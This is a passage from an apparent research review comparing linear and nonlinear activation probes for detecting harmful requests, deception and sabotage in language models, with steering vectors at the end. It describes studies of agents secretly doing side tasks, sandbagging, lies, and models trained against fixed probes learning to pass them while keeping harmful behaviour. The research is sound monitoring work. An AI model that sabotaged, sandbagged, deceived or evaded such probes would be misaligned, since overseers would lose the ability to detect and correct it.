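The first stage has an easier task when it escalates requests by topic. The two Wi-Fi questions from the toy model, one about a neighbour's network and one about the user's own, both concern network access, so a topic probe could escalate both and leave the second-stage language model to determine which user means harm. The first stage would still work if intent had a curved encoding, as long as topic had a linear one. However, the second stage has to process more harmless requests.

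OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) describes a similar two-tier system. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the first tier is a "fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is related to biology, and a check that uses more compute follows only when necessary. The first tier may not use activations, and OpenAI may have changed the design for later models.

Anthropic has also added a check that doesn't depend on a probe's score. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude rates the safety of a conversation after each of its responses. The system adds a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude answers with the type of harm, if any, and a priority for human review. Because the whole model produces this rating, the check can use information in any form that the model can use.

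On Claude Fable 5, with false positives held to 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had judged possibly harmful. For high-priority conversations, the detection rate was 94%. Between June and October 2026, it also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, though they could have missed it for reasons unrelated to how Claude encodes harm. Self-assessment runs after the response, so it can help Anthropic find harmful users but can't block the response it assesses.

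## How much harmful intent do nonlinear probes find that linear probes miss?

When researchers train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same prompts, the nonlinear one usually detects harm better by about one point on a 100-point scale. The gain is close to ten points for particular kinds of harm, but in some comparisons the linear probe does better. Developers need to know how many harmful prompts each probe catches at the same 1% false-positive rate, but few researchers report this. In a study of 12 small models that does, the best linear score caught 80% of harmful prompts and a nonlinear one caught 61%.

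### Adding one term at a time

Oldfield and colleagues designed a nonlinear probe that contains an ordinary linear probe, which makes the two easy to compare. They call it a truncated polynomial classifier. For an activation made up of the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, its score is

score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

The constant b and the first sum make up the linear probe. The second sum gives a weight to every pair of numbers, and the third gives one to every triple. The researchers continued up to groups of five. "Truncated" means a developer can stop after any term.

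Activations in Gemma-3-27B have 5,376 numbers, so the third sum alone would need about 155 billion weights. The researchers therefore built each higher term from 64 weighted sums:

term of degree k = λ₁(u₁·x)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·x)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·x)ᵏ

Each u is a list of weights, each λ is a single number, and every term has its own set of both. With k = 2, one of these sums alone could detect the slab. The full probe has 1.38 million weights, compared with 5,377 for the linear one.

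The researchers also trained the terms one at a time. They first trained a linear probe, then kept it fixed while they trained the squared terms to correct its mistakes, and so on. Any improvement over the linear probe therefore comes from the higher terms.

They used WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of which disguise a harmful request. They graded the probes by F1, which combines recall (the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are correct):

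F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The MLP has about as many weights as the polynomial.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial | Gain of polynomial over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

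Moving a linear probe to a better layer can raise its score as much as adding polynomial terms. The Llama results come from layer 16. At layer 12, the linear probe scored 84.62, slightly above the polynomial probe's score at layer 16. The polynomial probe scored 84.78 at layer 12, only 0.16 points above the linear probe.

Some of the gain also disappears on new kinds of prompts. In Qwen, the polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on held-out prompts from the training set, but by only 0.04 points on the test set. In all four models, both probes scored 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on the held-out prompts, a drop far larger than the gap between the probes.

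The gain of almost ten points is in accuracy on two categories of prompt in Gemma: private information about individuals, and social stereotypes and discrimination. Harm in these categories may depend on combinations of facts. For example, asking for an address is harmless if it belongs to a shop but may be harmful if it belongs to a private person. A polynomial probe can detect such combinations because it multiplies activation values together, but Oldfield and colleagues did not test this explanation. The two categories are also the best results out of many. Accuracy within a category doesn't hold the false alarm rate equal, so the polynomial probe could have gained partly by flagging more prompts of that kind.

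That objection does not apply to two of the tests on other datasets, where the polynomial caught more harmful texts and raised fewer false alarms, so it must have separated harmful from harmless texts better. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts that people sent to a chatbot, the polynomial caught 82.2% of the toxic prompts and flagged 8.0% of the others, while the linear probe caught 78.7% and flagged 12.5%. On texts from OpenAI's research on content moderation, the polynomial caught 90.0% with a false-positive rate of about 32%, and the linear probe caught 85.4% with a rate of about 33%. These false-positive rates are far above 1%, though, and the datasets define harm differently from WildGuardMix. For example, the polynomial flagged "Show me some bikini wallpapers", which ToxicChat labels harmless.

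When the researchers cut the 64 weighted sums in each term to one, the polynomial no longer reliably beat the linear probe. If harmful intent formed a clean slab along one direction, the square of one weighted sum should have been enough to find it. This is some evidence against a slab, although training might instead have failed to find the right direction.

### A test that is nearly too easy

Zhu and Khalili found no clear advantage for their quadratic probes, which each add one, two or four products of weighted sums to a linear score. They tested the probes on harmful prompts from three benchmarks and harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

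| Probe | Weights | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 | 92.9% | 0.997 |
| Quadratic, one product | 12,289 | 88.9% | 0.992 |
| Quadratic, two products | 20,481 | 91.7% | 0.980 |
| Quadratic, four products | 36,865 | 94.7% | 0.996 |

The probe with four products was the most accurate, but the linear probe ranked the prompts best. This suggests that the linear probe's threshold was in the wrong place. If two groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread and the AUROC is 0.997, a well-placed threshold classifies about 97% of cases correctly. So the four-product probe's higher accuracy doesn't show that it found harmful prompts the linear probe couldn't separate from harmless ones.

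An AUROC of 0.997 also leaves little for a nonlinear probe to find. At most 0.6% of the harmful test prompts can have linear probe scores no different from those of harmless prompts.

Part of this test may have been too easy to show a difference between linear and nonlinear probes. Llorente-Saguer's *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that every prompt in AdvBench, one of the three benchmarks, ends in a full stop. Only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts end in punctuation, so a classifier that checks only for the full stop can separate the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

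### Angles instead of weighted sums

After removing the final punctuation, Llorente-Saguer compared two linear scores with a nonlinear one in 12 models from four families, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The set included base models, chat models, and chat models altered so that they no longer refuse. Each score was fitted on only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then tested on 670 harmful prompts and 750 harmless ones, including 250 that look harmful.

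The nonlinear score is the angle between the activation x and a learned direction w:

angle = arccos(w·x / (‖w‖ ‖x‖))

Doubling an activation x doubles the weighted sum w·x but doesn't change the angle between x and w. A threshold on that angle gives a cone-shaped boundary around w, whereas a linear probe's boundary is flat.

| Score | Average AUROC | Average detection rate at 1% false positives |
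|---|---|---|
| Linear, difference in means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Linear, trained to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Angle, trained the same way | 0.962 | 60.7% |

Switching from one linear direction to the other caught nine more of every 100 harmful prompts, even though the two directions were only about 9 degrees apart on average. Where a probe reads the activations mattered about as much. The main results use the highest value of each activation across the prompt's tokens. In the four chat models, reading the last token of the formatted prompt instead raised the detection rate from 81.3% to 90.8%.

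The exact rates are uncertain because 1% of 750 is only seven or eight prompts, so a few unusual harmless prompts set the threshold. For one model, the 95% interval for the better linear score ran from 46% to 84%.

WildGuard, a safety classifier with 7 billion parameters, caught 99.6% of the harmful prompts at the same false-positive rate, so the prompts that the linear scores missed usually contained enough evidence to recognise them. The small models could encode harmful intent nonlinearly in the missed fifth, but they may also have extracted less of this evidence from the text than WildGuard did.

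In the Qwen2.5 models, the angle had an AUROC above 0.95 from layer 2 to layer 20, which is most of the network, while both linear scores stayed below 0.80. This is the largest advantage for a nonlinear score on harmful prompts in these comparisons, but a different linear probe might still work in those layers. The ranking method starts its search from the difference in means, so a bad starting point could spoil both linear scores. For example, a few very large activation values could dominate the difference in means, while logistic regression on rescaled activations might still succeed. By layer 22, which Llorente-Saguer's selection procedure chose for these models, both linear scores worked well again, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99.

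An earlier study, Llorente-Saguer's *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), used angles to detect harmful prompts without training on any harmful examples. The method finds the direction along which the activations of 200 harmless prompts vary most. It then measures each new prompt's angle to that direction and flags the prompt if the angle is far above or below the harmless average. In six small Qwen models, it separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96.

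Within each model, the harmful prompts clustered on one side of the harmless ones, so they did not form the slab that a two-sided score can detect. In the Qwen3.5 models, harmful prompts had an average angle of about 103 degrees and harmless ones about 67. In the Qwen2.5 models, harmful prompts had the smaller angle. The harmful average was 2.3 to 2.5 standard deviations from the harmless average, measured by the spread of the harmless prompts. A single threshold would be enough if a few harmful examples showed which side to flag, but the method uses no harmful examples and therefore needs a two-sided score.

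The high AUROCs may also depend on punctuation, because the method reads the last token and all the harmful prompts came from AdvBench. In the later study, which removed the punctuation, a similar angle score built without harmful examples had an average AUROC below 0.78 and caught fewer than 5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. That score pooled all the tokens and measured angles from the average harmless activation, so punctuation may not explain the whole drop.

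### Lies and sabotage

Probes for deception leave more room for improvement. *Beyond Liars' Bench* includes a quadratic version of the polynomial classifier to test whether detecting deception needs a nonlinear probe. The researchers trained it and a logistic regression on 1,000 examples and tested both on four other kinds of lie. The table gives AUROCs from a layer about two thirds of the way through each model.

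| Kind of lie | Mistral 24B, linear | Mistral 24B, quadratic | Gemma 27B, linear | Gemma 27B, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about itself in a game | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Choosing wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

On average, the quadratic probe did worse than the linear one in Mistral and better in Gemma. Its largest gain was from 0.35, which is worse than guessing, to 0.54, which is slightly better. The quadratic probe may have overfitted its 1,000 training examples, a risk Oldfield and colleagues had raised for small datasets.

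The linear probe with an AUROC of 0.13 still separated lies from truthful answers. It ranked most lies below most truthful answers, so reversing its sign would give 0.87. The researchers also trained a logistic regression on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. This linear probe reached 0.95 on Mistral's denials of dangerous knowledge. A linear probe could therefore detect these lies when trained on suitable examples and applied to a suitable token, so the low scores in the table aren't evidence of a nonlinear encoding.

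In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used far more data and found one clear advantage for nonlinear probes. They trained probes on up to 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that a model has reason to believe are false. They then tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly doing a second task alongside the one the user requested. After each action, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

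Two of their probes differ only in the classifier. Both read the same token at six layers and average the scores from the layers where training went well. One uses logistic regression at each layer, and the other uses an MLP with 256 hidden units, which has about 256 times as many weights. Two other probes are nonlinear and also combine many tokens and layers. One is a small transformer, and the other, EFC, uses averages and covariances of the activations across tokens.

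In most of the larger models, the AUROCs of all four probes were within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probe reached 0.89, the MLP 0.94 and the two wider probes 0.98. The increase from 0.89 to 0.94 is good evidence that nonlinearity helped, because both probes read the same activations. With an AUROC of 0.89, the linear probe could be scoring up to 22% of the sabotage steps no differently from normal ones, and for the MLP the limit is 12%. The further increase to 0.98 could come from reading more tokens, from more nonlinearity or from both, as with Google's attention probes for Gemini.

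The wider probes also consistently beat the linear probe and the MLP at detecting when a model had changed its answer to a multiple-choice question because of a hint. This suggests that the extra tokens mattered more for this task than a curved boundary at one token. On the sabotage test, at a 1% false positive rate, EFC caught more sabotage than the other three probes in Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. Its covariances could detect a signal that is positive at some tokens and negative at others, which averaging would cancel out, but Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test whether this explains its success.

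### From a gap to a miss rate

To estimate how much harm a linear probe misses because it is linear, a developer could count the prompts that only a nonlinear probe catches. Suppose the developer tests both probes on 10,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts, and sets each threshold so that each probe flags 100 of the harmless ones. The linear probe then catches 700 harmful prompts and the nonlinear one 730. These invented results could break down as follows:

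| | Nonlinear probe catches | Nonlinear probe misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe catches | 670 | 30 | 700 |
| Linear probe misses | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

The nonlinear probe catches 60 harmful prompts that the linear probe misses. That is 6% of all the harmful prompts and a fifth of the linear probe's misses. The probes' totals differ by only 30 because the linear probe also catches 30 prompts that the nonlinear one misses.

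Some of the 60 prompts reflect ordinary variation in training, since even two linear probes would catch somewhat different prompts. The developer can estimate how many by training a second linear probe on a fresh sample of the same size and setting its threshold in the same way. If the second probe catches 35 prompts that the first missed, this variation could explain about 35 of the 60. The remaining 25 suggest that the first probe misses roughly 2.5% of harmful prompts because it is linear.

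The test also needs many harmful prompts. The difference of 30 has a 95% margin of error of about ±19 (1.96 × √(60 + 30)). With 100 harmful prompts and the same proportions, the difference would be 3 and the margin about ±6, so the developer couldn't tell which probe was better.

Published comparisons usually give only each probe's totals. The test on OpenAI's moderation texts is the closest real example because the linear and polynomial probes had almost the same false-positive rate. The polynomial probe caught 4.6 percentage points more of the harmful texts, equal to almost a third of the linear probe's misses. But both probes flagged about a third of the harmless texts, so this result is little help in estimating the difference at a 1% false-positive rate.

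### Why the estimate is not a bound

The 2.5% could be too high, because a nonlinear probe can compute whether a request is harmful from other facts the model encodes, even if the model never computed this itself. Suppose a model encodes two facts along separate directions: whether the user wants to publish or delete some records, and whether the records are private or belong to a public archive. Publishing private records and deleting the archive are harmful, and the other two combinations are harmless. If all four are equally common, a quadratic probe can classify every request correctly while a linear probe learns nothing, as with the chemistry and security requests earlier. The developer would be right to prefer the quadratic probe, but its success wouldn't show that the model had a curved or magnitude-based encoding of harm.

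A weak linear probe also inflates the estimate. In Llama-3.2-3B, most of the polynomial's advantage at layer 16 disappeared at layer 12. In the 12 small models, choosing the linear direction differently raised the detection rate by nine percentage points. If the developer compares a carefully tuned nonlinear probe with the first linear probe they try, the 60 prompts will include many that a better linear probe would have caught.

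The estimate could also be too low, because the nonlinear probe may overfit or miss the encoding. For example, an ordinary MLP failed on the onion code, and conventional networks had difficulty with nested spheres in many dimensions.

Even a suitable nonlinear probe can fail if an earlier step has removed the signal. Oldfield and colleagues average each prompt's activations over its tokens before applying the polynomial, so positive and negative values can cancel out, and no higher-order term can then recover them. The 240 harmful prompts that both probes miss could include such cases, as well as prompts that the model didn't represent as harmful.

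## When a harmful-intent probe fails, what is the usual cause?

In most published failures, the probe learned a feature that was only correlated with harm in its training data, such as the usual wording of harmful prompts, and then failed on prompts where that correlation didn't hold. Other failures come from a badly placed threshold or from reading the wrong tokens. A nonlinear probe trained on the same data usually fails too, and a linear probe retrained on the new data often works. Both findings are evidence that curved or magnitude-based encodings are not the usual cause. But researchers have looked for wording problems far more often than for unusual encodings, so we can't tell from the published failures how common each cause is.

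### Probes that learn wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models to distinguish one collection of harmful prompts from the everyday instructions in Alpaca. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. They caught between 0.4% and 43% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, which they weren't trained on.

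In some of these tests, probes flagged harmful prompts less often than harmless ones. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B, whose harmful training prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions, flagged 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. It had not been trained on either collection. A probe that had learned nothing would flag both at about the same rate, so this one had learned a pattern that misled it on new prompts. The pattern could be grammatical, since its harmful training prompts were questions and its harmless ones were mostly instructions. A probe that had learned to recognise questions would pass most AdvBench prompts as harmless because they are instructions.

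Wang and colleagues tested the influence of phrasing more directly. They had GPT-4o turn harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, but only 0% to 17% after GPT-4o rephrased them. Single words could also trigger the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of safe prompts like "How to kill a Python process".

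A nonlinear probe trained on the same data, an MLP with 100 hidden units, classified only about 23% to 30% of the "bread" prompts correctly, as did logistic regression. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections. With training data like that, any probe, linear or nonlinear, can succeed by learning the wording.

The researchers' conclusion that superficial learning is inherent to probing goes further than their evidence. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used training data from XSTest, where wording helps much less because safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. On types of prompt held out from training, linear probes on four models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.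 A linear probe can therefore learn more than keywords when the keywords don't reveal which prompts are unsafe.

### What an AUROC below 0.10 means

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more extreme result, in which removing the most predictive words from prompts cut the AUROC of linear probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. Reversing the sign of such a probe would give an AUROC above 0.90, as with the deception probe that ranked most lies below truthful answers. If removing the words had only destroyed the evidence of harm, the scores of the two groups would overlap and the AUROC would be close to 0.5.

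The two groups of edited prompts are still linearly separable, and along the same direction as before. The editing probably created a new difference between the groups, since neither a curved encoding nor a model that no longer represented which prompts were harmful would produce this result.

Suppose, for example, that a probe only counts alarming words, and that each harmful prompt contains three and each harmless prompt contains one. The probe's AUROC is 1. If the editing removes all the alarming words from the harmful prompts but leaves the harmless prompts alone, the harmful prompts score zero and the harmless ones still score one, so the AUROC falls to 0. A milder imbalance in the editing could have a similar effect.

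The result strongly suggests that the probes relied on the deleted words. But we can't infer much from it about whether the models encode intent, because the scores on edited prompts may mostly reflect the editing. Training a new linear probe on the edited prompts would help answer that question, if both groups had lost similar amounts of text.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports more ordinary losses. Filtering out text that revealed sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy or bias lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points out of 100. We would expect drops of that size when probes lose some of their evidence.

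*The Illusion of Intent* also proposes training probes on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. In a pilot study, this substantially improved robustness on such pairs. The improvement came from better training examples, which a nonlinear probe would also need.

### Retraining on the new data

The most informative test of a failed linear probe is to train another linear probe on the kind of data where the first one failed. If the new probe works, the information was linearly readable. Yoo and Skapars (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on deceptive role-play and tested it on two insider-trading tasks and one sandbagging task. Its AUROC on sandbagging was only 0.61. A linear probe trained on other sandbagging examples reached 0.87, even though it could use only the 100 directions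 along which the role-play activations varied most.

By the limit from the section on encodings, an AUROC of 0.61 would allow almost 80% of the sandbagging responses to score no differently from honest ones. The limit for the retrained probe is 26%, so most of the apparent blind spot came from the direction the original probe had learned. The remaining responses, at most 26%, could include some with a nonlinear encoding, some with wrong labels, and some that the model did not represent as deceptive.

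The role-play data contained a better direction than the one the original probe learned. The researchers used labelled examples from the new tasks to choose 8 to 15 of the 100 directions, then trained the probe's weights on role-play alone. This raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.83 on sandbagging and from 0.71 to 0.93 on one of the insider-trading tasks. The original probe had mixed useful directions with others that only worked for role-play. When the researchers instead chose the directions that best separated honest from sandbagging responses, the weights trained on role-play did worse than chance on sandbagging. Some of those directions probably separate lies from honest answers in both datasets but with opposite signs.

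*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) compared five kinds of probe, linear and nonlinear, for detecting malicious prompts across 29 public datasets. On held-out prompts from datasets used in training, the basic linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. With one whole dataset held out of training at a time, the five probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.81 and 0.92. Accuracy fell from over 99% to 77.5% for the basic linear probe and 82.1% for the best nonlinear one.

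Most of that remaining gap between the two probes closed without a nonlinear classifier. A linear probe that averaged activations over the last 16 tokens was 80.0% accurate. Another linear probe, which read the activation at the end of a short fixed text appended to every prompt, reached 81.5%.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared wordings for this added text. An instruction to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised a linear probe's average AUROC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already close to its ceiling. An instruction to classify the prompt using the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well.

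In Gemma, different sources of malicious prompts seem to have separate directions, and the added instruction aligns them. With the instruction, AUROC on a source held out from training rose from 0.74 to 0.93. This could mean that the original probe had learned too narrow a direction. But the instruction also lets the model do new computation, which might turn a curved encoding into a linear one. The added instructions also improved MLP probes, by 0.9 to 1.6 points on average, so a more flexible boundary had not already solved the problem.

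In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) provide evidence that a probe can overfit even when its boundary is linear. They compared boundaries optimised on labelled prompts with boundaries based only on the average safe and unsafe activations. Combined across the layers of nine models, the optimised boundaries had an AUROC of 0.954 on familiar benchmarks, against 0.911 for the class averages. On the hardest held-out benchmarks, the class averages separated safe from unsafe prompts more reliably. Their main probe also used a nonlinear score based on the nearest training prompts. When all the benchmarks were included in training, that probe did no better on the hard ones than a combination of linear scores (0.883 against 0.886).

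### Thresholds and tokens

A probe can rank prompts well and still fail because its threshold is in the wrong place. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and applied it to OR-Bench, a separate benchmark. It caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts there, because the probe scored them lower. A nonlinear probe can fail the same way, since its scores can also shift between datasets. The remedy is to reset the threshold on suitable prompts.

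A new threshold would not fix everything, though. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the benign ones that merely sound harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The AUROC for distinguishing toxic prompts from harmful-sounding benign ones was between 0.67 and 0.84, so no threshold could separate the two well.

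The probes seem to respond partly to how alarming a prompt sounds. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.03 above that of a classifier given only the text. But a nonlinear encoding of harm would also fit these numbers. Tsatsos didn't test a nonlinear probe or train a linear one on OR-Bench, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from this experiment.

False alarms can also come from the rule that combines token scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied probes like Anthropic's, whose training gives most weight to the highest-scoring parts of a conversation. With these probes, a few technical terms can make a harmless discussion between biologists look dangerous. The researchers trained their probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so that one high-scoring window would not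 be enough to trigger an alarm. They also added a penalty for uneven scores within harmless conversations.

The new probe still takes a weighted sum of each token's activations. It improved the detection rate at 1% false positives by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes. AUROC was already 0.974, and a reported 31.2% cut in the remaining error would raise it to about 0.982. In these tests, linear probes missed harmful conversations that a better-trained linear probe caught. A linear probe also failed on very long prompts, which Kramár and colleagues describe as another difficult change in the data, mainly because of how it combined tokens.

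Typing errors show how much a probe's result can depend on which token it reads. David and colleagues made about three small errors in each prompt, mostly near the end, where their linear probe read its activation. The detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. In separate measurements, a typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees but left the norm almost unchanged. Most of the effect disappeared within ten tokens.

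In a direct comparison of the two remedies, moving the linear probe to a later token prevented most of the loss, while using a nonlinear probe did not help. The linear probe lost 12.0 percentage points at the original token, and an MLP reading the same token lost 12.5. A linear probe reading the end of the appended text, about 30 tokens later, lost only 0.6.

### When the model changes

Developers often want to keep a probe when they replace a model with a newer version. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

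A rotation of 35 degrees lowers a probe's performance only a little. If the two groups are round Gaussian clouds with equal spread, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them, which is 82% at 35 degrees. In the Llama reasoning model, a probe trained on that model had an AUROC of 0.930, so the formula predicts about 0.886 for the old probe. The old probe scored 0.897, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where movement doesn't affect the score.

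Directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt was longer than average, also rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models. A linearly readable concept stays linearly readable after rotation, so rotation is no reason to switch to a nonlinear probe. If the old probe becomes inaccurate, a developer can train a new linear one.

He, Sel and colleagues tested a harder case, using models fine-tuned to communicate in ciphers. Probes trained on the original models still detected harmful intent with an AUROC of about 0.99, which is hard to explain if the probes only recognised familiar words.

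Some training might make safety harder to detect with a linear probe. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) found that linear probes for positive and negative emotion were clearly more accurate on models with more than about 2,000 numbers per activation. They argue that the linear structure that helps these probes also makes large models easier to steer into harmful behaviour, so they tried to weaken it. One of their defences inserts an extra layer that compresses each activation into fewer numbers and then expands it again.

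This made the models harder to steer, and the researchers' argument implies that it could weaken linear probes too. They give a bound on how well a weighted sum can fit random labels, which grows in proportion to

√(D/N)

where D is how many numbers each activation has and N is the number of examples. Cutting D to a quarter halves the bound. But a lower bound also means less overfitting, which is good for a probe. If harm still lies along one direction after the squeeze, a linear probe can read it as before. The theory therefore leaves open whether probes would suffer. If one did, comparing freshly trained linear and nonlinear probes would show whether the concept had become curved or had simply been lost. Reading a layer before the squeeze might avoid the problem.

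Training can also teach a model to evade a particular probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines whether monitoring still works when developers use probes to train a model to be less harmful or more honest. When the probes stayed fixed, the models learned to pass them without giving up the harmful behaviour, whether the probes were linear or nonlinear. Behaviour improved when the researchers kept updating the probes during training. For example, an honesty score for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

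The researchers then trained fresh linear probes on the improved models. For harmfulness, these probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before the training. For dishonesty, they had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. Training against nonlinear probes gave similar results. If the training had moved harm into a curved encoding, the fresh linear probes should have done much worse.

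This is encouraging, but the harmful answers in the main test came from an existing dataset, not from the fine-tuned models. Fresh probes could succeed by recognising harmful text in the model's input, even if they would miss some of the harmful text it generates.

### An experiment to tell the causes apart

A developer could separate these causes by changing one part of the monitor at a time. Suppose a linear probe does well on its original test but misses most harmful prompts from a new source. The figures below are invented, and every row except the first uses a threshold that flags 1% of the new harmless prompts.

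| Monitor | New harmful prompts caught | What the improvement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe, old threshold (flags 0.2% of harmless prompts) | 30% | |
| Old probe, new threshold | 42% | The threshold was too high |
| New linear probe, trained on prompts from the new source | 75% | The old probe had learned a poor direction |
| New nonlinear probe, same training prompts and tokens | 78% | Some of the information may be nonlinear |
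| The model itself, asked whether each prompt is harmful | 97% | The model can recognise harm that neither probe reads |

Of the percentage points that the probes recovered in this example, the poor direction accounts for 33, the threshold for 12 and the shape of the encoding for at most about 3. Some of those 3 could come from chance or better tuning, as in the earlier comparisons of linear and nonlinear probes.

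The last 19 points are harder to interpret. The encoding may not suit either probe, or the model may work out that a prompt is harmful only when asked whether it is. Wang and colleagues found that three models classified 96.5% to 100% of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts correctly when asked, although probes on the same models failed on new data. The developer could train a linear probe at the end of the question. If that probe works, the information is linearly readable by that point, but it could have been either missing or curved beforehand.

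The new linear probe could also succeed by using a new shortcut. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe that detected malicious instructions placed visibly on an AI agent's screen. To check what the probe had learned, the researchers added similar-looking harmless overlays and a baseline that used only four metadata values. The results indicated that the probe's AUROC of 0.998 could come from detecting overlaid text, whether malicious or not. For harmful prompts, the equivalent control is a harmless prompt with nearly the same words. A developer who suspects that a model update caused the failure should also run the old probe on both versions of the model with identical prompts.

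## What happens when a steering vector meets a curved or magnitude-coded concept?

A steering vector pushes every activation by the same amount in the same direction. If a concept is encoded as a position on a circle, that push moves some activations toward the target and others away from it. If a concept sits in the middle of an axis, the usual method for computing a steering vector gives no vector. Researchers have built steering methods whose push depends on the activation, and these often work better than a fixed vector in small models. But such methods can also help when a concept lies along an ordinary direction, so their success is only weak evidence of curved encodings. No company appears to have said publicly that it uses steering against harmful intent in a product.

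### One push, seven days

Place the seven days evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and Tuesday at 51. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). As a probe, it separates the two days perfectly, and adding it to Monday gives exactly Tuesday. A developer might hope that it means "one day later". Adding it to Thursday, which is at 154 degrees, gives

(−0.90, 0.43) + (−0.38, 0.78) = (−1.28, 1.22)

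This point is at 136 degrees and 1.76 from the centre, well off the circle. Thursday is still the nearest day, but the point is 18 degrees closer to Wednesday than before.

| Starting day | Angle after the push | Distance from the centre | Nearest day | Intended day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 51° | 1.00 | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | 81° | 1.58 | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | 109° | 1.86 | Wednesday | Thursday |
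| Thursday | 136° | 1.76 | Thursday | Friday |
| Friday | 165° | 1.32 | Thursday | Saturday |
| Saturday | 198° | 0.63 | Friday | Sunday |
| Sunday | 0° | 0.25 | Monday | Monday |

The vector works for three of the seven days, and it moves Friday and Saturday back by a day. One of the three successes, Sunday, is doubtful because the steered activation is only a quarter of the way out from the centre. Gupta and colleagues found that activations move inwards when a sentence is less definite about the day.

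Rotating the circle by 51 degrees would move every day to the next one. Each day would move the same distance, 0.87, but in a different direction. Thursday, for example, would move by (0, −0.87).

### A concept in the middle

In the slab example, a concept is present at 0 on an axis, and the prompts without it are split evenly between −3 and +3. The difference in means is therefore zero and can't steer anything. A developer who knew the layout could choose a vector of +3 by hand. This would move the prompts at −3 to 0, where the concept is present, but it would also move those at +3 to +6 and those at 0 to +3, where it is absent. If half of all prompts had the concept at first, only a quarter would have it afterwards.

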